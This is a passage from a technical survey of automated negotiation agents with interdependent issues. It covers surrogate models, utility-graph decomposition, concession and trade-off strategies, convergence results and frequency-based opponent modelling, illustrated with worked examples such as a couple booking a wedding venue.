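| 0.02 | 0.035 to 0.058 | up to about 55 |
| 0.03 | 0.050 to 0.072 | up to about 7 |

Tykhonov recommends 0.02. Even 400 candidates is very few compared with the 9.8 million possible bids on five issues with 25 values each. With ten issues, the number of candidates also stayed manageable in most runs, but exhaustive search was impossible, so it is unknown how much utility the agent lost.

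The random functions were all quadratic, so they change smoothly from one bid to the next. Tykhonov says that the method needs this smoothness and argues that real preferences usually have it, because people can hardly make sense of preferences that jump around. On this view, the box-shaped constraints of the 2014 competition are an unrealistic test. That may be true of narrow boxes scattered at random, but some ordinary preferences do change abruptly. For example, a delivery is worth much less if it arrives the day after the fitter has left than if it arrives the day before.

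Computing the averages can also take a lot of work. With ten issues of ten values each, the average for a single value covers a billion bids. If the agent knows the formula and it is a polynomial, it can calculate the averages directly. If it has only query access, it has to estimate them from a sample. In a large outcome space full of boxes, few sampled bids will have a utility near 0.75, so the bell-shaped weights leave almost nothing to average. WAID therefore suits agents that know their own formula or have few enough issues to look up most of the bids.

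### Fitting a quadratic to sampled bids

Þórsson's agent doesn't need the formula, and it keeps the interactions between pairs of issues. It looks up a sample of bids and fits a quadratic polynomial to them:

û(x) = c + Σ bᵢ·xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ

The second sum includes the square of each issue and the product of each pair. With 50 issues, this surrogate has 1,326 coefficients, while a linear one has 51. An agent would normally need at least as many sampled bids as coefficients. Þórsson adds a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the fit possible with fewer bids and stops the surrogate from following the sample too closely.

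A quadratic surrogate is a compromise between a linear and a cubic one. The highest point of a linear surrogate is always in a corner of the region where the agent fitted it, whereas a quadratic can have a single peak inside that region. A cubic could follow the true function more closely, but with 50 issues it could have as many as 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) points where all its slopes are zero, and the agent would again have to search a rugged function.

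One peak is far too few for a function made of dozens of boxes, so Þórsson's agent fits a separate quadratic in each of a set of small cubes. It places the cubes near bids that either party has already made, assuming that bids close to a proposed one are also likely to be acceptable. It measures closeness by adding up the differences on all the issues. Covering the whole outcome space would take too many cubes, since ten issues with ten values each would need almost 10 million cubes that are two values wide.

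Within a cube, the agent looks up bids that follow a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly and avoids the clumps and gaps of random sampling. The agent generates the pattern once and shifts it from cube to cube. It then finds the highest point of each quadratic and keeps the best one.

The function f from the earlier example is itself quadratic, so six well-chosen look-ups are enough to reproduce it exactly, but the agent still has to find the maximum. The usual shortcut of solving for the point where both slopes are zero fails for f, because that point, (0.5, −2.5), lies outside the permitted range and isn't a peak. The agent has to move uphill within the limits, which for f always leads to (10, 10). With many issues, a quadratic that isn't dome-shaped can have many local optima, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Þórsson's agent uses a standard local method, L-BFGS-B,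 from several starting points. An agent that fits a surrogate still has to search, but it searches a smooth function whose slopes it can follow without further look-ups.

### Where the quadratic fails

According to Þórsson, the agent finds the best bid when the utility function has low complexity and performs reasonably well up to medium complexity. Beyond that, its results quickly get worse, and with narrow boxes that each restrict six issues, the bids it finds have a utility of about 0.

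Arithmetic on a single box shows why. Suppose a box adds 1 to the utility if the answers to several yes/no issues are all yes, and the agent has looked up every bid, so sampling plays no part. The table gives the value that the best-fitting linear and quadratic functions assign to a bid inside the box, where the true value is 1.

| Issues the box restricts | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
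| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The quadratic is exact for two issues, because a box on two yes/no issues is a pair term, but for ten issues it captures almost none of the box. With one box and complete data, both fits would still rank the right bid first. With dozens of overlapping boxes and a limited sample, the agent can't distinguish a bump of 0.05 from the errors in the rest of the fit.

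The table also explains why quadratic surrogates outperformed linear ones in Þórsson's experiments. They had a second advantage that the table doesn't show. If a box allows the values 4 to 7 on an issue with ten values, a quadratic surrogate can peak inside that range, while a linear one can peak only at the issue's lowest or highest value.

Þórsson concludes that the method needs more expressive surrogates for complex functions. Hadfi and Ito had already tried one, a sum of smooth bumps whose sides can be made nearly vertical, so that each bump resembles a box. The fit was very accurate but sensitive to the parameter settings, and they tested it only on boxes that restrict three issues and never in a negotiation.

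### The test against the 2014 agents

Þórsson also reports that the surrogate agent outperformed agents from the 2014 competition, which search the true function directly. Its win ratio was 80% to 85% in 1,200 negotiations, but this is weaker evidence for surrogates than it appears.

A win ratio measures how often an agent came out ahead but not how much it gained. Against Gangster, the genetic-algorithm agent that led the organisers' follow-up experiment, both sides averaged a utility of 0.000 on 50 issues, the largest outcome space, where searching a surrogate should have helped the most. Two of the competition's four scenarios with 50 issues gave each side 0.75 (before any discount) if the talks failed. The zero average therefore suggests that Þórsson's test did not include those fallback values, which had shaped some agents' strategies.

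The surrogate agent also had information that its opponents lacked. Þórsson assumes that the agent knows the number of issues and boxes in its utility function, how many issues each box restricts and how wide the boxes are, but not where they are. An agent can use these parameters to judge how hard it has to search. If it knows whether a random bid hits a given box 60% of the time or once in 15,625 tries, it can choose its sample size and the size of its cubes accordingly.

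The agents also differed in how they conceded and accepted, a problem the 2014 final shared. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, Þórsson would have had to test one bargaining strategy with and without a surrogate for finding bids, allowing the same number of look-ups in each case. The comparison between quadratic and linear surrogates comes closer, since the main difference is the formula the agent fits. It supports the conclusion that quadratic surrogates are better than linear ones, but it doesn't show whether an agent should use a surrogate at all.

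### Splitting the function at a few shared issues

Averaging and surrogates both change the utility function, and the agent has to accept the resulting errors. An agent that knows which issues interact may be able to divide the function into parts without changing any outcome's utility. Robu and Klein's method in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* relies on this.

In the earlier sale of four items, for example, all the interactions involve item 2, which cuts the value of item 1 by $5 and makes items 3 and 4 worth $4 each. Once the parties have decided whether to include item 2, they can decide on each of the others separately. The table gives each item's gain after the seller's cost of $2.

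| Item 2 | Gain from item 2 | Best gain from item 1 | Best gain from item 3 | Best gain from item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left out | $0 | $5 | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| included | $3 | $0 | $2 | $2 | $7 |

The best deal includes item 2 and is worth $7, with or without item 1.

In general, if there are *c* shared yes/no issues and the clusters contain g₁, g₂, … issues, the number of evaluations is

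2^c × (2^g₁ + 2^g₂ + …)

Robu and Klein's small example has eight issues, one of which links a cluster of four to a cluster of three. Checking every deal takes 2⁸ = 256 evaluations, while searching the two clusters separately for each value of the linking issue takes 2 × (16 + 8) = 48. The saving grows quickly with size. If one issue links two clusters of ten, the count falls from about 2.1 million to 4,096. Robu and Klein's figure of 336 million for 100 issues is too high, because removing the six shared issues leaves 94 for the five clusters, and clusters of 18 or 19 issues would need about 150 million evaluations.

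The formula also shows that the number of clusters matters, because with too few the largest cluster is too big to search, and with too many the number of shared issues grows. For graphs with 1,000 issues, Robu and Klein found that dividing them into about 40 clusters of 25 took the least work. To compare types of graph, they drew one of each with 100 issues and 100 interactions, and had the partitioning program divide it into ten clusters. The program needed three shared issues when a few issues had most of the interactions, seven when interactions were mostly between neighbours, and twelve when they were random. For clusters of the same size, twelve shared issues take 512 times as much work as three.

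### What the graph method needs

The graph method requires that the agent know its graph and that the graph be sparse. A box connects all the issues it restricts, so even a few boxes can make the graph dense. Suppose 25 boxes each restrict two of 20 issues, chosen at random. Each issue then interacts with at most 2.5 others on average, and the graph may well split. With 100 boxes that each restrict six of 50 issues, about 71% of all pairs of issues interact. With ten issues per box, about 98% do, and the graph can't usefully be split. The quadratic surrogate fails on these same functions, so the graph method doesn't help where the surrogate fails. Its advantage is that on sparse graphs it gives the exact optimum instead of an estimate.

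Robu and Klein's method also assumes that one party pays the other. The parties can therefore choose the bundle with the largest total gain and use the price to divide it. Because the total gain is a sum, it splits into clusters.

Without a price, the parties may need a bundle other than the one with the largest combined utility. Suppose each of two clusters offers a choice between a settlement worth 0.5 to the agent and 0.1 to the opponent, and one worth 0.3 to the agent and 0.2 to the opponent. The first has the larger sum, but choosing it in both clusters gives the opponent only 0.2 in total. If the opponent insists on 0.3, the agent has to choose the second settlement in one cluster but not both, so it can no longer settle each cluster independently.

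A variant of the method partly solves this. It lists every Pareto-optimal settlement for each cluster, then combines the lists into a Pareto frontier for the whole deal. The parties only have to say which of two deals they prefer, without revealing their utilities. On graphs of up to 100 issues, the variant took about 4 to 5.5 times as many queries. The combined list can also become long. Five clusters with 20 Pareto-optimal settlements each produce 3.2 million combinations for every setting of the shared issues.

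In both versions, a mediator questions the two parties and divides their joint graph, which contains the interactions that matter to either of them. An agent that negotiates without a mediator can use the method to find its own favourite bid, because that requires only its own graph. To find a deal that is good for both sides, it would have to add an estimate of its opponent's interactions, which makes the graph denser if they differ from its own. If each party has 50 interactions among 50 issues and none of them coincide, the joint graph has 100 and is twice as dense as the graphs in Robu and Klein's main tests.

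## Conceding and trading off with interdependent issues

An agent that can find good bids still has to choose one each turn. Agents usually lower a target utility over time and look for a bid that meets it. According to *Enabling Negotiating Agents to Explore Very Large Outcome Spaces*, 87% of ANAC agents rely on three kinds of search: finding a bid at a given utility, sampling bids, and finding a bid that keeps the agent's own utility but suits the opponent better.

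With additive utility, conceding and trading off take little computation. An agent can round each issue's contribution to three decimals and build a table of reachable totals, one issue at a time. For ten issues with ten values each, this takes about 100,000 steps, and the table then gives a bid for any target. If the agent also records, for each total, the bid that its additive model of the opponent rates highest, it can make trade-offs in about as many steps. When issues interact, a value has no fixed contribution to add, so the agent can't build the table this way.

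### Targets that fit no bid

The concession curve starts from the utility of the agent's best bid, which the agent may not know. In the 2014 competition's utility functions, the best bid was worth 1.0, but with 30 issues Mori and Ito's random sampling found bids worth only about 0.77. Suppose an agent with such a search starts with a target of 1, plans to end at 0.5 and concedes late, with β = 0.2. Its target stays above 0.77 for the first 86% of the negotiation, so it has no bid that meets the target during that time.

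The agent could repeat its best bid, but the opponent would learn nothing new. It could also treat 0.77 as its maximum. With a steady concession (β = 1), its target halfway through would then be 0.635 instead of 0.75, so it would concede an extra 0.115 only because its search was poor. If it then found a bid worth 0.9 and recalculated, its target would rise to 0.70, and it would be taking back a concession. The opponent can't see this directly and would notice only if the new bids were worse for it.

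Poor search also affects acceptance. An agent that accepts only offers that meet its target of 0.95 would refuse one worth 0.8, even if the best bid it has found is worth only 0.77. The older rule of accepting any offer at least as good as one's own next bid avoids this mistake, because the agent compares the offer with a bid it has found. AgentM, the 2014 winner, used a looser version. As Aydoğan and colleagues describe it, the agent accepts an offer worth more than the lowest utility it has asked for so far. That threshold never rises, so a single weak bid from a failed search lowers it for the rest of the negotiation.

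An agent's target utility may also match no bid. The couple booking a wedding venue have no bid worth between 0.3 and 0.8, so an agent with a target of 0.5 has to offer 0.8 or drop to 0.3. Other targets match several bids that have little in common. *Bilateral single-issue negotiation model considering nonlinear utility and time constraint* (Ren and Zhang, 2014) shows that both problems can arise with just one issue. A traveller who wants to fly around noon may value departures at 10:00 and 14:00 equally, and an agent that offers only 10:00 may miss a deal at 14:00. The paper's agent therefore makes multiple offers when several match its target, and an approximate offer when none does. With many interacting issues the same gaps and ties occur, but the agent first has to find them.

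Conceding one issue at a time can also fail. From June in the garden, changing one issue gives the couple a bid worth either 0.2 or 0.3. An agent with a floor of 0.5 refuses both, so if it changes only one issue per turn, it never reaches January in the hall, the deal that suits both sides best.

### What the 2014 finalists did

The finalists handled these problems with rules of thumb. Gangster, the agent with the genetic algorithm, set a minimum utility for its bids and a maximum distance from the opponent's earlier bids, and it lowered both over time. Early in the negotiation, it could propose bids from anywhere in the outcome space if they gave it high utility. Later, it had to settle for lower utility but stay close to what the opponent had asked for.

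The second limit also makes the search easier. If distance means the number of issues on which two bids differ, a domain with 50 issues of ten values each has about 100,000 bids within two changes of any given offer, few enough for an agent to check them all. But a good deal may lie far from everything the opponent has proposed. January in the hall is such a deal for a couple that keeps asking for June in the garden.

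AgentM based its concessions on the time left and the difference between the best and worst bids the opponent had made. To generate a bid, it used its own best bid, the opponent's best offer and the opponent's most frequent bid. AgentYK looked for bids similar to the opponent's past ones and took into account which values had appeared together, which matters when a value is attractive only in combination with another. It made extra concessions at most three times, near the end.

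Other agents mixed several concession schedules. Sato and Ito's WhaleAgent combined a hard schedule with a softer one for later in the negotiation. BraveCat combined a random element, a time-dependent one and a behavioural one that responded to the opponent's moves. Mixing is a sensible hedge when an agent can't tell whether a negotiation has stalled because the opponent is stubborn or because its own search has failed to find a suitable bid.

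### Offering the most similar bid

An agent can also try to improve the deal for its opponent without conceding. It stays on its iso-utility set and looks for the bid most similar to the opponent's last offer, on the assumption that the opponent will like bids similar to its own. The standard source is Faratin et al. (2002), whose algorithm starts from the opponent's offer and moves towards the agent's target in small steps. At each step it generates variants that are worth slightly more to the agent and keeps the one most similar to the opponent's offer. Similarity is a score for how alike two values of an issue are, which works for issues with only a few values.

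Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré (2006), in *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation*, point out that the similarity-based algorithm is limited to additive utility. For continuous issues, they replace the similarity score with straight-line distance, so the agent offers the point on its iso-utility line closest to the opponent's last offer. This "orthogonal" strategy needs no weights or additive formula.

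They tested it on a seller and a customer who negotiate over a subscription with a fixed fee and a price per article. The two can trade because they expect different amounts of reading. Suppose the customer expects to read 10 articles, while the seller expects the number to fall as the price rises, following 20 − 0.05 × price. At a price of 40, the seller would lower the fee by 16 in return for raising the price by 1. The customer would then save 16 on the fee and pay 10 more for the articles, a gain of 6. Further trades of this kind produce gains until the price reaches 100.

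If both sides only offer closest points, they move towards this deal very slowly. Somefun and colleagues therefore let one side, the seller, experiment by finding the closest point, shifting the price a little further in one direction and adjusting the fee to keep its own utility the same. If the customer's next offer is closer to the seller's iso-utility line than the previous one, the seller continues in that direction with larger steps. Otherwise it reverses direction and takes smaller steps. The table shows how much more utility the customer could have had, on average, without reducing the seller's utility. An efficient deal would score 0.

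| Customer's concession per round | Customer offers closest point, seller experiments | Both experiment | Both pick random points at their target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 14.2 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| 40 | 22.8 | 70.3 | 34.4 |
| 80 | 35.2 | 72.3 | 44.5 |

Faster concessions lead to worse deals because the agents agree before they have found the right trade. When both agents experiment, the result is usually worse than random because neither gets a steady response to learn from. So the method works only if the agents take different roles, but they have no channel for settling who takes which.

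The test is also easier than it looks. The inefficiency of random choice was already only 3% to 6% of the worst possible, so there was little left to gain. Neither side's utility has any interaction between the fee and the price. The customer's cost is the fee plus 10 times the price. The seller's expected revenue is the fee plus 20 times the price minus 0.05 times the price squared, which is curved in the price and linear in the fee. The strategy can run on interdependent issues, but this experiment doesn't test how well it would do on them.

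When issues interact, a bid's similarity to the opponent's proposal can be a poor guide to how much the opponent values it. Suppose the couple propose June in the garden and the venue replies with the most similar bid that it prefers, either January in the garden or June in the hall. The couple value these at 0.3 and 0.2, but they value January in the hall at 0.8, even though it differs from their proposal on both issues.

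Lai, Sycara and Li (2008), in *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, partly guard against this by allowing several offers per turn. The agent takes the best of the opponent's last offers and finds the closest point on its own iso-utility surface. It then offers that point and several others chosen at random nearby. The opponent can accept any of these or reply with several offers of its own, so each turn reveals more about the opponent's preferences. In their experiments, agents with complex preferences and no information about each other reached nearly Pareto-optimal deals, though this isn't guaranteed.

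The method also assumes that the agent can find its iso-utility surface. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues object that this may take an exhaustive search, and that many of the bids found would be useless because they would not interest the opponent. They developed their niching genetic algorithm in response.

### When the closest bid leads to a deal

Under some conditions, repeatedly offering the closest acceptable bid provably ends in agreement. Somefun and colleagues have a more limited result. If both sides have convex preferences and hold their targets fixed, successive offers don't diverge, but this does not guarantee that the offers meet. A party's preferences are convex if a mixture of two bids it would accept is also a bid it would accept.

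Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Bilateral Multiple-issue Negotiation with No Information about the Opponent*, prove that two agents with nonlinear utility functions can reach agreement this way while knowing nothing about each other's preferences. Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2013), in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, do the same for any number of agents. In their version, the agents speak in a fixed order and follow these steps:

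1. Each agent opens with its own best bid.
2. On its turn, an agent accepts the current offer if it finds it acceptable.
3. Otherwise it lowers the utility it demands, according to its concession strategy.
4. It takes a weighted average of everyone's latest offers.
5. It proposes the point closest to that average among the bids that give it exactly the utility it now demands.

The proof assumes that every issue varies continuously and that agents are willing to concede all the way to their reservation values. Each utility function must be strictly concave, so that a mixture of two different bids is always worth more than the average of their utilities, and the set of bids each agent would accept at its reservation value must be strictly convex. The bids acceptable to everyone, which Zheng and colleagues call the zone of agreement, must also form a region with a nonempty interior. If the acceptable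 sets touched at only one point, the offers might keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it.

Under these assumptions the agents always converge on an agreement. If they all reach their reservation values in finite time, they also agree in finite time. *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* adds that convergence doesn't depend on which concession strategy they use. Earlier results on alternating projection covered two fixed sets, but here there may be many sets, and each one grows as its agent concedes.

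These assumptions allow some interaction between issues. For example, the utility function 1 − x² + xy − y² is strictly concave, and the best x for a given y is y/2, so what the party wants on one issue depends on the other. But a concave function cannot represent preferences with two good regions and a bad one between them, and without concavity the procedure can fail even in a very small case.

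Suppose two colleagues need to agree on a time for a call. One is free from 8:00 to 10:00 and from 16:00 to 18:00. The other is free from 11:00 to 12:00 and from 17:00 to 18:00. The first proposes 10:00. The second replies with their closest free time, 11:00, and the first colleague's closest free time to that is 10:00 again. They can repeat these two offers forever, although 17:30 suits them both and neither has anything left to concede. If each were free for one unbroken stretch and the two stretches overlapped, the second colleague's first reply would be a time that worked for both.

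Sending a few nearby alternatives wouldn't help the two colleagues unless "nearby" included times six hours away. The widely separated samples of Sánchez-Anguix et al. might help, because the first colleague's agent would have samples from both stretches of time and could propose 10:00 and 17:00 in the same turn.

The hypercube functions of the 2014 competition violate almost every assumption. Issues have whole-number values, the functions are flat inside boxes and jump at the edges, and the acceptable bids usually form many separate pieces. The averaging step stops making sense, since the average of two bids in separate boxes may lie in neither, and the average of two issue values, such as June and January, may not be a valid value. The fifth step also gets much harder. Finding the closest point at a given utility is a standard optimisation problem when the function is concave, but with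 boxes the agent has to search for it.

How good are the deals when the assumptions hold? Zheng and colleagues compared them with the Nash solution on randomly generated problems:

| Agents | Average rounds to agreement | Joint utility as a share of the Nash solution's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 95 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 97 | 0.90 |

The loss is 7% to 12%, which is respectable for agents that have no information about each other. The loss hardly grows with the number of parties.

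### Why an agent would concede at all

Convergence is of little use if an agent does better by refusing to concede. Zheng and colleagues address this with a reactive rule. On its turn, an agent uses its own utility function to measure how much each other agent's latest offer improves on that agent's previous one, then concedes by the smallest improvement. If the improvements are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, it concedes 0.01. If any agent stops conceding, the smallest improvement soon becomes zero and every agent stops. In one simulation with five agents and three issues, one agent stopped conceding partway through, the other four noticed within a few rounds, and the talks ended without a deal although one was available.

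Zheng and colleagues argue that conceding is rational because an agent can't be worse off with an agreement than with a breakdown. This argument is convincing against stopping altogether, but less so against conceding slowly or stopping shortly before a deadline in the hope that the others give in. The paper leaves hard deadlines to future work. The figures in the table also come from a time-dependent schedule, so they don't measure how good the deals are under the reactive rule. Later experiments in *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* did find the method robust to the deviations tested.

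Interactions can also make a real concession look like a retreat. The couple opened by asking for the garden, so the venue might move from January in the hall to January in the garden as a gesture, lowering its own utility from 0.9 to 0.4. But the couple only wanted the garden for a June wedding, and their utility falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Under the reactive rule, they would conclude that the venue had stopped conceding, and stop too. When two parties with additive utility want opposite things on an issue, giving way on it always helps the other side, but with interactions, which direction helps can depend on the rest of the deal. Somefun and colleagues' tit-for-tat customer also responds to the improvement it perceives, but ignores offers that get worse, so it doesn't retaliate but gives the venue nothing in return.

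### Equilibrium offers

Game theorists work out what two agents would offer if both reasoned perfectly. In a 2006 paper, Fatima and colleagues used this approach to compare three ways of negotiating several issues: as a package, in parallel but separately, and one after another. The package was best for each party and was the only one with Pareto-optimal outcomes, because only a package lets the parties concede on one issue in return for a concession on another.

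The proof covers only utility that is ultimately linear, even in the part on interdependent issues. When issues do interact, the case for negotiating them as a package looks even stronger. Suppose the couple and the venue each send one assistant to settle the month and another to settle the place. The pair discussing the month expects a garden party, so the couple's assistant holds out for June and gets it. The pair discussing the place expects a January wedding and quickly agrees on the hall. The result is June in the hall, worth 0.2 to the couple and 0.3 to the venue. Settling the issues in sequence does better if the two sides agree on January first, since both then want the hall, but agreeing on June first rules out the best deal.

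Fatima and colleagues also studied agents that are unsure of each other's weights, but know that the weights are one of *r* possibilities. Suppose two agents have two rounds to divide two pies, which lose half their value in the second round. The agent that makes the first offer values the pies at 5 and 1. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its opponent values them at 1 and 2, and a 10% chance that its opponent also values them at 5 and 1. If the talks reach the second round, the opponent takes everything, which would be worth 1.5 or 3 to it.

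The first agent can offer enough to satisfy either kind of opponent, which leaves it with 3. Or it can offer only three quarters of the second pie, which the more likely kind of opponent would accept, and keep 5.25. The second offer has an expected value of 0.9 × 5.25 = 4.725, so the agent makes it, and one time in ten the agents don't agree until the second round. In general, each refusal rules out one possibility, so the agents agree by round 2*r* − 1 at the latest, or by the deadline if that comes sooner.

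Fatima and colleagues expect this timing to carry over to nonlinear utility, because it depends on what the agents know and not on the shape of their utility functions. However, the calculation time grows with at least the cube of *r*, multiplied by the time needed to find one best trade-off, which is a hard optimisation problem when utility is nonlinear. The number of possibilities is also likely to be larger, since the interactions between an opponent's issues can vary in many more ways than a short list of weights.

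In 2009 Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings compared two ways round this difficulty, again for divisible issues with deadlines and discounting. Agents can negotiate the whole package using linear approximations of their utility functions, or they can use the true functions and settle the issues separately and in parallel. Both methods give an approximate equilibrium in a manageable time. In some cases separate talks are better for one of the agents and raise social welfare, so the package loses its clear advantage once the agents have to approximate their utility functions. But separate talks need each issue to have a value of its own, so they suit utility functions that are curved on each issue much better than preferences like the couple's.

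A bound on the approximation error also bounds the loss in utility. Suppose an agent's approximations of both utility functions are never off by more than ε, and it uses them to search for its best bid that gives the opponent at least *r*, now a required utility. The bid it finds may give the opponent only *r* − ε, so the opponent may refuse it. For the agent, this bid is at most 2ε worse than the best bid that truly gives the opponent at least *r* + ε, because the agent's estimate of its own utility can be off by ε for each of the two bids.

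This guarantee is useful for smooth functions, though pessimistic. The averaged version of Þórsson's quadratic example was off by at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its best bid could have been up to 0.53 below the true optimum, but the actual loss was 0.08. For the couple, the best additive fit is off by 0.325 on every bid, so the guarantee is only to be within 0.65 of the best deal, which is of very little use.

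### Learned bidding strategies

An agent can also learn how to bid from many practice negotiations. Bagga and colleagues' neural network predicts only a target utility, so the agent still needs another way to find a bid at that target. When issues are interdependent, this design still has the problems of gaps, ties and unknown maxima, although training could teach the agent to set targets that its search can usually meet.

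A network could instead choose the bid directly. Suppose it has learned that June in the garden and January in the hall are equally good offers. If it picks the month and the place independently, each with even odds, half of its bids will be June in the hall or January in the garden. It can avoid this by choosing the month first and then choosing the place based on the month. Language models write offers this way, one word after another, so their design doesn't rule out handling interactions between issues. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* used additive scores, however, so it doesn't test whether they do.

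In *Automated Negotiation and Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting for Efficient Procurement*, Mohammad and Chen (2026) trained a negotiator to agree on delivery dates with suppliers, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The utility of a delivery schedule is its similarity to the buyer's procurement plan, which comes from a demand forecast.

Whether the issues interact depends on how one measures similarity, and Mohammad and Chen don't specify the measure. Suppose the plan calls for 10 units on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and nothing arrives on Monday. The best delivery on Tuesday is still 10 units if each day counts separately, but it is 20, to make up for Monday, if the measure compares the total received so far with the planned total. The second measure is probably closer to what a factory needs, and it makes the days interdependent.

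The results they give are reductions in inventory, in percent:

| Product | Negotiation with an average-based forecast | With a numerical forecast | With a forecast from numbers and text | With perfect knowledge of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 10 | 10 | 24 | 31 |
| Gold | 8 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Gas | 10 | 19 | 29 | 34 |
| Silver | 8 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

In these four cases the agent bargained with a time-based concession strategy instead of the trained negotiator, so the table doesn't test learned bidding. The columns differ only in how well the agent knew its own utility function. For gold and silver, the better forecast more than doubled the gain from negotiating.

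## Working out what the opponent wants

An agent can make a deal better for the other side only if it has some idea which bids that side likes. Offering something similar to the opponent's last bid is a crude method, and it didn't work for the venue when the couple asked for June in the garden. Most agents therefore build an opponent model from the offers they receive.

### Counting values

The frequency model, which treats the opponent's most common values as its preferred ones, also has to guess the weights. It assumes that issues on which the opponent rarely changes its mind are important to it. In one common version, the agent does the following after each offer:

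1. For every issue, count how often the opponent has offered each value.
2. Score each value by dividing its count by that of the issue's most common value.
3. Weight each issue by the share of offers that contain its most common value, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Another version compares each offer with the previous one and raises the weight of every issue that stayed the same.

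Suppose the customer with the kitchen fitter has made ten offers. Nine asked for delivery on Wednesday and one for Tuesday. Five offered €400, three €420 and two €450. The most frequent choice has a share of 0.9 for delivery and 0.5 for price, so delivery gets a weight of 0.64 and price 0.36. Wednesday at €450 then has an estimated utility of 0.79 and Tuesday at €400 only 0.43, so the seller should keep the Wednesday slot and ask for more money. The ranking is sensible, but the estimates are rough. The customer's real score for Tuesday was 0.6, and the model gives it 0.11 because the customer has had little reason to offer it.

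Frequency modeling takes little computation. With 50 issues of ten values each, the agent keeps 500 counters and updates 50 of them per offer. In *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, Tunali, Aydogan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017) say that it outperforms more complex Bayesian models, but warn that its assumptions may not hold in realistic settings. It assumes that the opponent's utility is additive, and that the opponent starts near its best bid and concedes gradually. If the opponent only repeats one bid, the agent gives every issue the same weight and learns nothing about the opponent's priorities.

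Bayesian models depend on the same two assumptions. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends the method of Hindriks and Tykhonov, in which the agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent's utility function. The agent also assumes a concession curve, which it uses to estimate how much utility the opponent is aiming for in each round. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the opponent's offer has about that much utility under it. The number of hypotheses grows factorially with the number of issues (there are 3.6 million ways to rank ten issues by importance), though Hindriks and Tykhonov have approximations that scale better. The 2026 version adds a language model that extracts evidence from what the opponent writes, but every hypothesis is still an additive function.

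Competition agents also still count the values in their opponents' bids. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an entrant that updates a frequency model with every bid it receives and uses the estimates to decide when to concede. NegMAS, the platform ANL runs on, includes a frequency model that, according to its documentation, assumes linear additive utility.

### Two good combinations

The couple booking a wedding venue are happy with either June in the garden (AX) or January in the hall (BY), but dislike the two mixtures. If they make ten offers, alternating between the two good bids, then June, January, the garden and the hall each appear five times. Counting appearances therefore gives every value the top score and both issues the same weight. If the couple instead offer June in the garden seven times and January in the hall three times, the estimates get worse.

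| Bid | Couple's true utility | Frequency model, five offers of each | Frequency model, seven and three | Counting pairs, seven and three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX: June, garden | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BY: January, hall | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| BX: January, garden | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| AY: June, hall | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

In the first case, the model doesn't distinguish the good bids from the bad ones. In the second, it ranks January in the hall last, although the couple have proposed it three times and have never proposed either mixture.

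Better statistics wouldn't help, because the error comes from the additive form. An additive function must give the two good bids the same average utility as the two mixtures, but the couple's true averages are 0.9 and 0.25. A Bayesian learner with additive hypotheses has the same problem however many offers it sees. Even if the couple wrote that they want the garden only in summer, and a language model understood the sentence, no additive hypothesis could represent that preference.

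With four possible bids the damage is small, because the venue can accept one of the couple's own offers. The damage grows when the agent assembles new bids from values it believes the opponent likes. If a deal contained five linked pairs of this kind and the agent picked at random between equally scored values, only about one bid in 32 would get all five pairs right.

The weights can also mislead. Suppose the couple never change the menu because they don't care about it, while their offers split evenly on the month and on the place. The model gives the menu half of the total weight and the other two issues a quarter each, but a venue gains nothing by conceding on the menu.

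### Keeping the combinations

The 2014 finalists faced opponents with interdependent issues, and several finalists stored more than counts of individual issue values. Aydoğan and colleagues briefly describe the models.

AgentM, the winner, tracked how often the opponent used each value and worked from the opponent's "most frequently asked" bid. How well this works depends on whether the opponent actually made that bid. Suppose the couple offer June in the garden four times, January in the hall three times and March in the hall three times. An agent that picks the most common value on each issue ends up with June in the hall, which the couple never proposed and value at 0.2. AgentM had some protection against this because it also used the best offer it had received, which was a complete bid whose values the opponent had proposed together.

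AgentYK counted single values (BidElement) and pairs of values (PairBidElement). As the last column of the table shows, a simple pair count puts the four bids in the right order for the couple, apart from a tie between the mixtures. Fifty issues with ten values each have 1,225 pairs of issues and 122,500 pairs of values, which a computer can easily store.

Counting pairs of values is not always enough. Suppose a client negotiating over three optional extras proposes four packages equally often, one with no extras and one for each pair of extras. For any two extras, each of the four yes/no combinations appears in a quarter of the offers. The pair counts therefore give all eight possible packages the same rating, including the one with all three extras, which the client has never proposed. Hypercube constraints can link ten or more issues, so the problem is realistic.

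Another finalist, kGAgent, divided each of the opponent's bids into parts made up of several issues and counted how often each part appeared. Larger parts can capture interactions among more issues, but there are far more of them. Fifty issues with ten values each have 19.6 million possible combinations of values for three issues. The agent needs to store only the combinations it has seen, but it has no information about the rest. Each offer gives a model that counts triples information only about bids that share at least three values with that offer, so the model needs many more offers than an additive model to make useful estimates.

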